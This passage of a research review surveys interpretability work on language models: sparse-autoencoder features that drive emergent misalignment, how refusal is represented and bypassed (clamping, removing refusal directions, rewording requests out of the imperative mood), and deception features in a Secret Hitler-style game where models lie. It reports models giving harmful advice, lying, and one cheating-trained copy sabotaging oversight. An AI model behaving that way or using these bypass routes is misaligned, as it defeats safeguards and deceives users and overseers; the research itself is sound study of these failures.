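Steering with this vector adds five times as much irrelevant material as secrecy, so the output could easily fall apart before the secrecy has any effect. Averaging over 100 pairs reduces the unrelated part to about 5/√100 = 0.5, and the similarity becomes

1 / √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

A feature's direction comes from training on a very large amount of text. The comparison with dense steering therefore measures how well each method works for someone who has a finished dictionary and two examples. It doesn't measure how well dense steering can work with more examples, which the researchers note may be available in most applications. They also acknowledge that their search over strengths was not systematic and that they judged the outputs by eye, although they felt confident they had not missed any interesting results.

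They see the dictionary's main value in how easily it helps researchers find concepts. Training it takes a lot of compute but has to be done only once. Afterwards, searching for a new concept usually takes one or a few prompts, whereas dense steering may need a new dataset for each concept. The dictionary can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. These advantages matter little for a behavior that researchers can already name and illustrate with hundreds of examples, such as flattery or insecure code.

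### Having a feature and using it

Templeton and colleagues repeatedly warn against inferring too much from the existence of these features. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A model needs to represent flattery to summarize a play about a courtier, and security holes to find them in a user's code. The training text contains many betrayals, sycophants and killer robots, so they would expect a model to learn features for them. They also note that models were already known to show these behaviors when jailbroken or without adequate safety training, and conclude that the mere existence of the features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

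The researchers point out that the hateful text they produced with a clamp does not mean the model would write such text in normal operation, and Anthropic adds that the praise feature means only that Claude could be sycophantic. The paper presents the features as plausibly useful for safety and leaves it to later work to establish whether they are.

The researchers consider it more important to find out when the features are active. They wanted to know, for example, which features are active during jailbreaks, and whether features could reveal that fine-tuning had made a model more likely to behave badly. Clamping can't answer these questions because it fixes a feature's activation from outside, so it doesn't show when the model would activate the feature on its own.

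## Features that turn broad misalignment up and down

Templeton and colleagues left open whether features could reveal that fine-tuning had made a model more likely to behave badly. A year later, OpenAI researchers studied this question in models they had deliberately made misaligned, and measured how often those models gave harmful answers.

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the examples seems to matter more than the code. The measured rate of misalignment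 depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 percent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

### Misalignment from bad advice

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by reproducing the effect with other kinds of bad data. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. One subtly wrong answer told a user who got nosebleeds in the sauna to take aspirin beforehand, which makes bleeding worse. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and others on secure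 and insecure code.

The researchers gave every copy 44 open-ended prompts, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly, and had another model grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or if it promoted illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power did not count on its own. They sampled a new answer whenever one was garbled, off topic, absurd or a refusal.

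Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without refusal training, and in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers.

### Comparing the dictionary before and after

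To find out what had changed inside the model, the group trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They used the base model, before chat training, and 136 billion tokens of ordinary training text, because they expected the concepts behind the surprising generalization to have formed at that early stage. They then used this fixed dictionary to read the activations of both the original chat model and the fine-tuned copies. This works only if fine-tuning leaves the model's internal directions mostly in place, which is a reasonable assumption after a brief run on 6,000 examples but less so after a long one.

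For each feature i, they computed the change in average activation on the 44 prompts:

Δ_i = (mean f_i in the fine-tuned model) − (mean f_i in the original model)

They averaged Δ_i over nine misaligned copies, ranked the features by it and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases. A large increase does not show that a feature causes anything, so they steered the model with each of the 1,000 and graded the answers again. The steering added a fixed multiple of the feature's direction at every token:

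x′ = x + α · m · d_i

Here m is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer. The formula is the same as for dense steering, except that the direction comes from a dictionary feature. If α = 0.4 and the direction is perpendicular to x, the new vector is about 8 percent longer than x, since √(1 + 0.4²) ≈ 1.08, and points about 22 degrees away from it.

The researchers tried all 1,000 features at a strength of 0.4. They then took the 40 that raised misalignment the most, tested each at 15 strengths and reported its effect at the highest strength that left no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Without this limit, a feature could look powerful because it made the model incoherent. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) still calls the method something of a blunt instrument, because at the strengths that produce misalignment, steered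 answers are sometimes incoherent or break off abruptly.

### The "toxic persona" feature

The feature that the researchers named the toxic persona controlled misalignment more strongly than any other. Raising it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and more of them as the strength increased. When asked for its one wish, the steered model chose unlimited control over everyone's life and death. Lowering the feature in the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment by different amounts. OpenAI reports almost complete suppression in the copy fine-tuned on insecure code and a weaker effect in the one fine-tuned on bad legal advice, so the second copy's misalignment must depend partly on something else.

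In ordinary text, the feature activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as German airmen in the Second World War laughing about their attacks, a schemer in fan fiction and a man boasting about how he seduces women. In chat data, it activates on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues tested this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary requests. The feature was more active on a randomly chosen character-based jailbreak than on a randomly chosen ordinary request about 96 percent of the time, and 93 percent of the time for other kinds of jailbreak.

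The steered answers sound like a comically evil character. They resemble the flattery in the style of a film villain that Templeton and colleagues got from Claude 3 Sonnet, but here the feature used for steering also became more active in unsteered models fine-tuned only on bad advice.

It is not obvious why training on bad car advice should raise this feature's activation, since the advice contains no villains. To find a reason, Wang and colleagues steered the original model toward the toxic persona and measured its loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on every set of wrong answers and rose on almost every set of correct ones, so activating the persona is one way for fine-tuning on wrong answers to lower the loss. They propose that a model learns many personas from its original training text and that narrow bad data strengthens those that make the bad answers more likely. Under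 this account, the model changes on other subjects too because each persona comes with a range of behavior. The o3-mini experiments fit this account, since the models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes described themselves in their written reasoning as a "bad boy" or as an alter ego from a well-known jailbreak.

Besides the toxic persona, the ten features with the strongest effects included several for sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews, and others for conflict in fiction and for understatement. These features produced different kinds of misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature increased factual errors. No single feature produced the same mix of misbehavior as any of the fine-tuned copies.

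### Predicting which models are misaligned

The change in the toxic persona feature's activation separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Even its activation on one prompt was enough to classify them accurately. These results are less impressive because the researchers had picked the feature by studying many of the same models.

The group also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data, always using 6,000 examples. Misaligned answers appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or when three quarters of the code was insecure. The feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5 percent bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. The activation also rose in a copy trained to cheat on programming tests. That copy scored zero on the 44 prompts, but in other tests it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often than a copy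 trained without cheating.

An auditor wouldn't normally have prompts that already bring out the problem, so the researchers repeated the ranking using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100, so someone reading the list would have found them. However, two of the ten strongest features dropped out of the top 1,000, and an auditor would still need to know which behavior to test for when steering.

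### A few correct examples undo most of it

A small amount of correct data reversed the misalignment. The researchers trained the copy fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code further on secure code, four examples at a time. About 120 examples brought misalignment down to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5 percent after 35 steps.

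These figures overstate the repair. On a broader set of prompts, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The copy repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona activation fell but did not return to the baseline. Unrelated good data seems to suppress the broad misbehavior but remove less of what the model learned from the bad data.

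### The same pattern in open models

Similar features were found in smaller models with public weights. In 2025, Arditi and Chen trained dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, then looked for the features whose directions best matched the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' average activations at the last token before the answer. These included features for villains, cruelty, psychological manipulation and jailbreaks that ask for an evil alter ego. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work.

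Setting ten such features to zero in each model substantially reduced misaligned answers, but did not eliminate them, and the text stayed coherent. Activations of the same features also rose, though less, when Arditi and Chen fine-tuned the models on good medical advice. A rise alone therefore does not show that the training data was bad, which makes these features harder to use as an early warning. Arditi and Chen released their dictionaries so others can check and extend the results.

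Vetter and colleagues did so and added two of Google's open Gemma models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, to cancel out changes caused by the subject alone. From the 200 features that rose most in each field and the 200 that fell most, they chose around 30 per model whose labels mentioned topics such as jailbreaks, deception or refusal. They steered with each one and graded 240 answers to eight questions. They counted a result only if at most 10 percent of the answers were incoherent.

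| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Rates after bad fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 21–27% |

The strongest feature in the larger Gemma model activates on attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "evil" mode, much like OpenAI's toxic persona. Steering with a single feature caused far more misalignment in that model than any of the bad fine-tuning did, but less in Qwen. The highest rates are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many features and strengths. Arditi and Chen had already reported three of the four effective Llama features and one of the effective Qwen features.

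Vetter and colleagues also ran a control that the Claude 3 Sonnet examples lacked. For three of the models, they steered with 50 features drawn at random from those that had changed most. The best coherent misalignment rates of these features averaged between 0.06 and 0.20 percent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the hand-picked features. Choosing features by their labels helped, but 80 percent of the chosen features still failed to cause misalignment. How much a feature had risen during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered.

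Lowering the harmful features also reduced misalignment in some cases. Lowering one Gemma 2 feature, associated with megalomaniac declarations, brought misalignment close to 1 percent in all three fields. But lowering the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not suppress it consistently, and copies fine-tuned on bad security advice were the hardest to repair.

### One feature or several

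The OpenAI group's own later work weakens the case for a single controlling feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that a feature can rise during fine-tuning without causing the bad behavior. Their alternative needs only the misaligned model. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, each pair to the same prompt, and scored each feature's contribution to each answer with a variant of the attribution that Templeton and colleagues had used for single words:

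attribution_i = −(g · d_i) · ((x − x̄) · d_i)

Here g is the gradient of the loss over the whole answer, and the baseline is x̄, the average activation over many prompts, instead of zero. The researchers ranked features by the difference in score between the misaligned and aligned answers. The top 100 features by this measure included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation.

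The top-ranked feature activates on heated political argument, and steering with it produced violent and inflammatory rhetoric. Steering raised misalignment by 53 percent, presumably percentage points, because the model showed none before steering. The same feature ranked first in a separate study of a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and raised that behavior by 40 percent. A feature with such broad effects may represent extreme or dramatic language in general, which would make it a poor indicator of any particular fault.

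Misalignment also involves features that fall during fine-tuning. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applied the original method to the 1,000 features that had decreased the most. The feature with the largest drop is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 percent in every misaligned copy, which no other feature on the list did as well. Many of the features that best restored good behavior had little effect when lowered in the original model. OpenAI concludes that some features drive misalignment and others protect against it. Vetter and colleagues also found protective features in open models. For example, raising a feature for statements about the assistant's role cut Llama's misalignment after bad medical training from 22.9 to 1.7 percent.

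Nadaf found evidence for a small group of directions without using a dictionary. He had Qwen 2.5 14B write a response and then read that response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the text was the same, the difference in activations reflected only how the model represented the speaker. Four directions were enough to summarize this difference in each of four fields, and the four sets of directions overlapped far more than expected by chance.

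When Nadaf removed these shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing, and adding the shared directions to the untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 percent. Nadaf calls the directions necessary and sufficient for the effect. But removing them also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so misalignment may have fallen to zero partly because the model failed to learn from the training data at all.

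*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) disputes the assumption that bad fine-tuning moves the model from one intact persona to another. It argues that the fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep personas apart and act them out consistently. The evidence comes from questionnaires that models answered in different roles. Fine-tuning on insecure code reduced a measure of answer stability by 65 percent on average, while fine-tuning on secure code reduced it much less. The paper also reports that, with no role assigned, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave answers bunched near the top of the scale, unlike the original models when they played toxic characters.

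The steering results show that a persona direction can produce misalignment in an undamaged model, but they don't rule out that a fine-tuned model has both a stronger toxic persona and a weaker grasp of personas in general. The researchers propose to separate the two by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original questionnaire answers in every assigned role. If the assistant still turned harmful, the shift in persona would not require the weaker grasp.

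## Clamping that overrides refusal training

The misaligned copies of GPT-4o had learned their bad behavior from fine-tuning, but Claude 3 Sonnet was an ordinary production model that Anthropic had trained to decline harmful requests. Templeton and colleagues still got it to write two kinds of text it would normally refuse, each time by raising the activation of a single feature.

### A scam email and a stream of abuse

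The scam-email feature activates on fraudulent messages, such as one promising a transfer of 41 million dollars through a barrister, and on conversations about such messages. Anthropic presumes it helps the model recognize scams and warn users about them. Claude ordinarily refuses to write a scam email, but it drafted one when the researchers clamped the feature to a high enough value. Anthropic says the clamp overcame the model's harmlessness training, and that users cannot manipulate its models this way.

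The researchers raised a feature for the forbidden content and did not lower anything connected with refusing. This overrode Claude's refusal. The result is surprising if Claude declines such requests because it recognizes fraud, since a stronger fraud signal might then be expected to make the refusal firmer. Perhaps later layers use the feature both to recognize scams and to write them, and the second use has more effect at high strength. The clamp may also have overwhelmed whatever signal carried the refusal. One example is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

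The other clamp raised a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its observed maximum, twice the top of the range the researchers mostly explored. Claude alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for writing it. It called the abuse hate speech, called itself biased and concluded it should be removed from the internet. The researchers found this unnerving, both because the content was offensive and because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

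The clamp held the feature at the same value on every token, so the feature was as active when Claude wrote the condemnation as when it wrote the abuse. Some other part of the model may have responded to the text already written and briefly outweighed the clamp's effect, which would fit a conflict between the clamp and the training. But racist posts on the internet often draw furious replies, and a feature for hatred and slurs may well be active on those replies too. If so, the alternation between abuse and condemnation would follow a common pattern in online text. Claude condemned itself instead of another speaker, which is slight evidence for a conflict, but an angry reply that the model directed at itself would look much the same.

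### From recognizing harm to declining

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm and then decline. Templeton and colleagues found evidence of the first step when they asked Claude how to synthesize methamphetamine. The answer began with "I", and they used attribution to rank the features that contributed to the next word, "cannot". The top-ranked feature was active on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. It represents harmful subject matter in general, not the act of declining. The refusal therefore seems to draw on a broad judgment that the subject is harmful, though the evidence comes from one word of one answer.

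Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether recognizing harm causes the refusal. They studied two small open chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and searched for features that affect refusal across seven kinds of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama turned up for every kind. The researchers took these to be refusal features and took the rest, which turned up only for some kinds, to represent particular harms such as violence or drugs. They then suppressed the harm features and measured how much the refusal features weakened just before the model's answer:

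suppression = (A − A′) / A

Here A is the normal activation of the refusal features, and A′ is their activation during the intervention. The result was 0.48 for Gemma and 0.51 for Llama, so the refusal features' activation fell by about half. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times as large gave only 0.05 for Gemma and 0.19 for Llama.

This supports a causal chain from harm to refusal, although half of the refusal signal remained and must depend on something else. The sorting of features into harm and refusal is less certain, because Yeo and colleagues considered only features whose directions were close to a known refusal direction. Some of their harm features could be refusal features that respond to only one kind of request.

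Their jailbreak study compared disguised harmful requests that had fooled the models with blunt rewrites that the models refused. The refusal features were 73 percent less active on the disguised versions in Gemma and 40 percent less active in Llama. When the disguise had failed, the differences were only 18 percent in Gemma and 10 percent in Llama. On the successful disguises, the harm features were 49 percent less active in Gemma but only 10 percent less active in Llama, so Llama seems to have detected most of the harm in requests that it went on to fulfill.

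Studies of whole activations, without a dictionary, also separate recognizing harm from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the last token of a request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the formatting tokens that follow group by whether the model refuses. Steering along the harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects in a test designed to tell them apart. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harm becomes readable in the middle layers of a multilingual model and is represented much the same way in every language. The cosine similarity between the harm direction for English and those for several Indian languages was about 0.90. The change that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and it became about six times larger between the middle and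 late layers.

### The single refusal direction

In the best-known result about refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in open chat models depends on a single direction, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, removing this direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

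Later work agrees that one direction can control refusal, but not that there is only one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes whole cones of directions that do so:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λ at least zero

The vectors b₁ to bₖ are perpendicular to one another, and every mixture r strengthens refusal. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The study found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. This helps explain the 2024 result, because a difference of averages yields one vector, and if that vector lies in the cone, it will control refusal on its own and make the mechanism look one-dimensional.

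*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of different kinds of request, including those that are harmful, are incomplete, call for abilities the model lacks or treat it as human. The researchers computed a direction for each of 11 categories in three open models. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, half of which the model had originally refused. With a direction added, Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of the harmless ones.

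Rates so close to the maximum leave little room for differences, but the paper reports the same trade-off at weaker settings. The directions make a model more likely to refuse without making it better at recognizing which requests it should refuse, which is a problem for anyone who wants to raise refusal features as a defense. The wording of the responses did vary. The direction from requests that treat the model as human led to refusals that stressed that it is a machine, and the direction from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

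Using a dictionary, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features shared by many refusal categories and a long tail of features, such as those for legal disclaimers, that belong to only one or a few. Steering with the average direction of ten refusal features reproduced the effect of the dense directions, while randomly chosen features had much less effect. But the shared core does not account for all refusals. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the requests that they had other reasons to decline, such as missing information.

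A refusal direction may work partly by setting the first word of the reply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a dictionary to split one model's refusal direction into several features that reflect a manner of speaking. Only one had a causal effect, and it worked by making the model begin its reply with "As", presumably as in "As an AI". The study contrasted refusals with wrong answers, so its result may not apply to refusals of harmful requests.

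### Backups and unhelpful labels

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (AAAI 2026), looked for sets of features that refusal depends on in the same two small models that Yeo and colleagues had studied. Across 861 harmful prompts, they found 110 such features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Of these, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts where they mattered until the researchers suppressed other features, as if the model had backups for refusing. A list of the features active during a refusal would leave these out.

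The researchers also raised some of the backup features on harmless questions. Gemma at first described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher strengths it called meditation illegal and declined to discuss it. This order matches the proposed chain from harm to refusal. Llama became incoherent and repeated the word "no", which only hinted at refusal.

Labels did little to explain these features. Many of the automatic explanations mention punctuation or programming. In a small study, three people read the explanations and the examples that activated each feature most strongly, then chose the kinds of harm the feature represents. Only 13 percent of their majority choices matched the kinds of harmful request that activated the feature. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary would produce clearer features. The features may also be part of a mechanism that doesn't divide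 neatly into human categories of harm.

### An ability behind a gate

These findings suggest a possible explanation for the scam-email clamp's effect. A model learns to write scams from its original training text, refusal training adds a mechanism that blocks this ability, and the clamp bypasses that mechanism. It is hard to dispute that the model already had the ability, because a clamp adds no new capabilities. Several research groups have also found that lowering refusal-related features in open models weakens their safeguards, which is direct evidence that the blocking mechanism is separate from the ability.

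Refusal training may work partly by strengthening a tendency to refuse that models have already learned from ordinary text. Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that models refuse a substantial number of requests even before chat training, and that the refusal directions of chat models also work in these earlier versions.

The strongest evidence for this reading doesn't involve clamping. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 100 harmful requests, originally phrased as commands, in seven other grammatical forms with the same meaning. It tested 16 open models and counted a request as successful if at least one of ten attempts produced a harmful answer. The most effective form raised the success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model. These requests are ordinary text, so the extreme internal states that clamping causes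 can't explain the models' compliance.

Klerings and colleagues then tested whether the models failed to notice the harm. They built a simple classifier from the activations on harmful and harmless commands and applied it to the other forms. It was right about 70 percent of the time in every form, even though refusals fell. That is well short of perfect, but the harmless prompts were written to resemble the harmful ones.

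To find what the refusals depended on, the researchers used a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B to identify a feature for commands and imperative verbs. When they raised it, the model refused every harmful request it had previously fulfilled, compared with an average of 18 percent for three random features at the same strengths. It also began to refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless lookalike requests. The 100 percent refusal rate is partly a result of the method, because the researchers chose the feature for its influence on the refusal direction and set its strength high enough to cross the usual threshold for refusing. The comparison with random features is stronger evidence. Lowering the feature led to harmful answers for only 8 percent of the commands, so phrasing is one of several conditions for refusing.

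The researchers traced the problem to the training data. In three public collections of fine-tuning data, between 59 and 87 percent of the prompts ended in a command, depending on the collection and the stage of training. They then fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with safety examples phrased only as commands and one with examples in many forms. For the phrasing that had worked best against the first version, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 85 percent to 8 percent in the second. But the success rate of harmful commands rose from 0 to 23 percent, which the researchers suggest is because the second version saw fewer safety examples phrased as commands. Refusal training does seem to create a gate, but whether a request gets through depends partly on how it is worded.

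### A state the model doesn't reach by itself

Another possible explanation for the scam email and the hateful text is that a strong clamp puts the model into a state that no input would produce. What the model writes in that state may reveal little about how its refusals normally work. Templeton and colleagues lean toward this view of the hatred clamp, which they say might be thought of as forcing the model to do something its training taught it to resist strongly.

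The Golden Gate Bridge clamp gives this reading some support. Claude has no special safeguard for the fact that it isn't a bridge, yet the clamp made it say it was one. If a strong enough clamp can displace almost any normal behavior, then displacing a refusal is not evidence about refusal training in particular. On either reading, the model was able to write the scam email. The readings differ on whether the clamp exploited a weakness specific to refusals or was strong enough to override almost any behavior.

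Some evidence suggests that clamping doesn't override refusal through force alone. When Prakash and colleagues suppressed the same number of randomly chosen active features instead of the ones they had identified, Llama complied with none of the harmful requests and Gemma complied with five. Yeo and colleagues found that jailbreak text alone pushed the refusal features well below their usual level, so a model can reach a state with weakened refusal features without clamping. The same can't be said of a model with a hatred feature clamped to 20 times its maximum, and Templeton and colleagues don't compare the activations of the clamped Claude with those of a jailbroken Claude.

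Clamping can also affect behavior other than safety. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) compared the directions of features that predict harmful answers with those of features that identify the prompt's language, using three open models and eight languages. In the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where the safety signals were strongest, the average cosine similarity was about 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. In Gemma 2 9B it was around 0.1.

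They then set five of these features to zero while the models answered questions in Hindi. All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less of their text in Hindi, while Gemma kept writing in Hindi. The judges rated 95 percent of Gemma's answers as fully fluent, compared with 76 percent for Llama and 79 percent for Qwen. They also replaced Qwen's harm features for Vietnamese with those for Chinese, and the share of its output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. The same swap in Llama, at a layer where the two sets of features had little in common, reduced the share by less than one point.

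Some of the damage may come from the method. Upadhyaya and Sikdar did not add back the error term. They also trained their own dictionaries for Llama and Qwen but used Google's for Gemma, which makes the models harder to compare. Poor reconstruction probably doesn't explain all of the damage, though, because Llama's Vietnamese stayed fluent in 98 percent of answers in the exchange test.

These results can be reconciled with *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, in which harm looked alike in all languages, because the two studies measured different things. That paper examined how a model represents harmful requests in its middle layers, while the other study looked for features that predict harmful answers, mostly in the late layers, where the model is also selecting which language to write in. Upadhyaya and Sikdar likewise found that safety features overlap most between languages in the middle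 layers. A clamp that acts on the recognition of harm may therefore be cleaner than one that acts close to the output, at least in models such as Llama and Qwen.

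## Clamping to reduce deception

Templeton and colleagues also clamped features to make Claude 3 Sonnet more truthful, and this worked in their one case study. Raising a secrecy feature had led the model to plan a lie, so they wanted to know whether features could also help detect or reduce deception. Later attempts to control lying with deception features in open models had mixed results.

### A word Claude could not forget

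In the case study, a user asks Claude to "forget" a word. A transformer can't do this, because the word stays in the conversation and the model can still use it when processing later tokens. Without a clamp, Claude claims to have forgotten the word anyway.

The researchers looked at the features active just before Claude's final reply and noticed one for inner conflict, which in ordinary text activates on people torn between choices. When they clamped it to twice its observed maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

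A clamp adds no knowledge, so Claude was already able to give the right answer when it made its false claim. One prompt can't establish that Claude had also registered a conflict between the request and the truth, or that the clamp led it to favor the truth. The researchers chose the feature from those active on this same prompt, and there may have been hundreds of them. As with their other clamps, they report no success rate and no control with an unrelated feature.

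Claude's original answer is also an unusual kind of lie. Replying "done" to "forget I mentioned it" usually means promising not to bring the subject up, and Claude may have been following that convention. Clamping the openness feature might also make the model disclose more without making it more honest. Asking the clamped model to keep a password from a stranger would help distinguish greater disclosure from greater honesty.

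The paper's appendix lists features for people who mislead others or lie about what they have done, but the case study does not lower any of them. Other researchers lowered similar features in another model the following year.

### Lying to win a game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts the party game Secret Hitler into a test in which lying is the easiest way to win. Three Liberals play against a Fascist and a Fascist Leader, and the Fascists win if the other players elect their leader president within ten rounds. Each model received a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds and was told that it was the Fascist Leader. In the sixth round, two players demand to know which side it is on, and one warns that silence will count as an admission. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and the new president can pardon offenders.

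All 38 models lied at least once. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied in every trial, while xAI's Grok 3 lied in two out of ten. Each model played between 2 and 30 trials, too few for precise rates. The prompt also told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the researchers acknowledge that they can't make any claim about spontaneous deception. All six models that played a version with Snails and Slugs also lied at least once, so political language was not necessary for the lying.

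To see whether features could reveal the lies, the group searched Google's public dictionaries for Gemma 2 for labels related to deception, dishonesty, manipulation and falsehood. Most of the expected features stayed inactive. Of the five they name, only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The other four included one labeled as deception and betrayal and another as deception and manipulation. However, an appendix describes the betrayal feature as "consistently flagged", and it is unclear whether this means the feature was active during the lies or only turned up in the keyword search. The group also used text from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stockbroker, lied about insider trading. Because Gemma was processing another model's lies, this tests whether its features respond to deception, not whether they help produce it.

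The steering tests used Llama 3.3 70B and a dictionary from Goodfire, an interpretability company whose tool set each feature on a scale from −1 to +1. In the Snails and Slugs game, the researchers adjusted more than 100 features for deception, lying, scheming, identity and related ideas. Even with the deception features at their lowest setting, the model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the Slug leader. It lied with the "tactical deception and misdirection methods" feature at either end of the scale. For comparison, the researchers could stop the model from mentioning bananas by adjusting a feature for them.

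The appendix reports a few exceptions:

- Fully suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged the coherence of the text.
- Raising a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations led to guilty admissions that resembled public apologies.
- Raising a feature for people falling for trickery made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not.

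Steering also sometimes changed the form of the lie. Changing identity features often reduced the output to repeated fragments such as "I am". The researchers suggest that the labels may be wrong, or that a feature may influence how the model deceives without determining whether it does.

The paper gives no lie rates for individual features before and after steering, so a partial effect could easily have gone unnoticed. A feature that cut lying from nine games in ten to six in ten would look like a failure in a handful of trials. Suppressing features one at a time is also a weak test if the dictionary has split deception into many of them. And if a feature is inactive during a lie, setting it to zero changes nothing. That would connect the inactive features to the failed steering, but the group observed the inactivity in Gemma and did the steering in Llama.

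DeLeeuw and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading, sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, and compared average feature activations. The activations clearly separated trades from refusals. In one of the two dictionaries, however, the features that differed most were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code that executes trades. The separation may therefore reflect the wording or format of the examples. Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about it.

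### Deception features and claims of experience

One of the features that failed to stop Llama from lying had a large effect in a different experiment. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) studied when models claim to be conscious. They used a prompt that tells a model to focus on its own act of focusing and keep feeding its output back into its input. GPT, Claude and Gemini models usually described some kind of experience after this prompt, but most denied having any after the control prompts.

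To test whether such claims were role-play, the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with deception and role-play features from the Goodfire dictionary. They gave it the self-referential prompt and then asked whether it was subjectively conscious. In each trial, they jointly set two to four randomly chosen features to values either between −0.6 and −0.4 or between 0.4 and 0.6. They ran 50 trials in each direction and then applied the same steering to other tasks.

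| Test | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to be conscious after the self-referential prompt | 96% | 16% |
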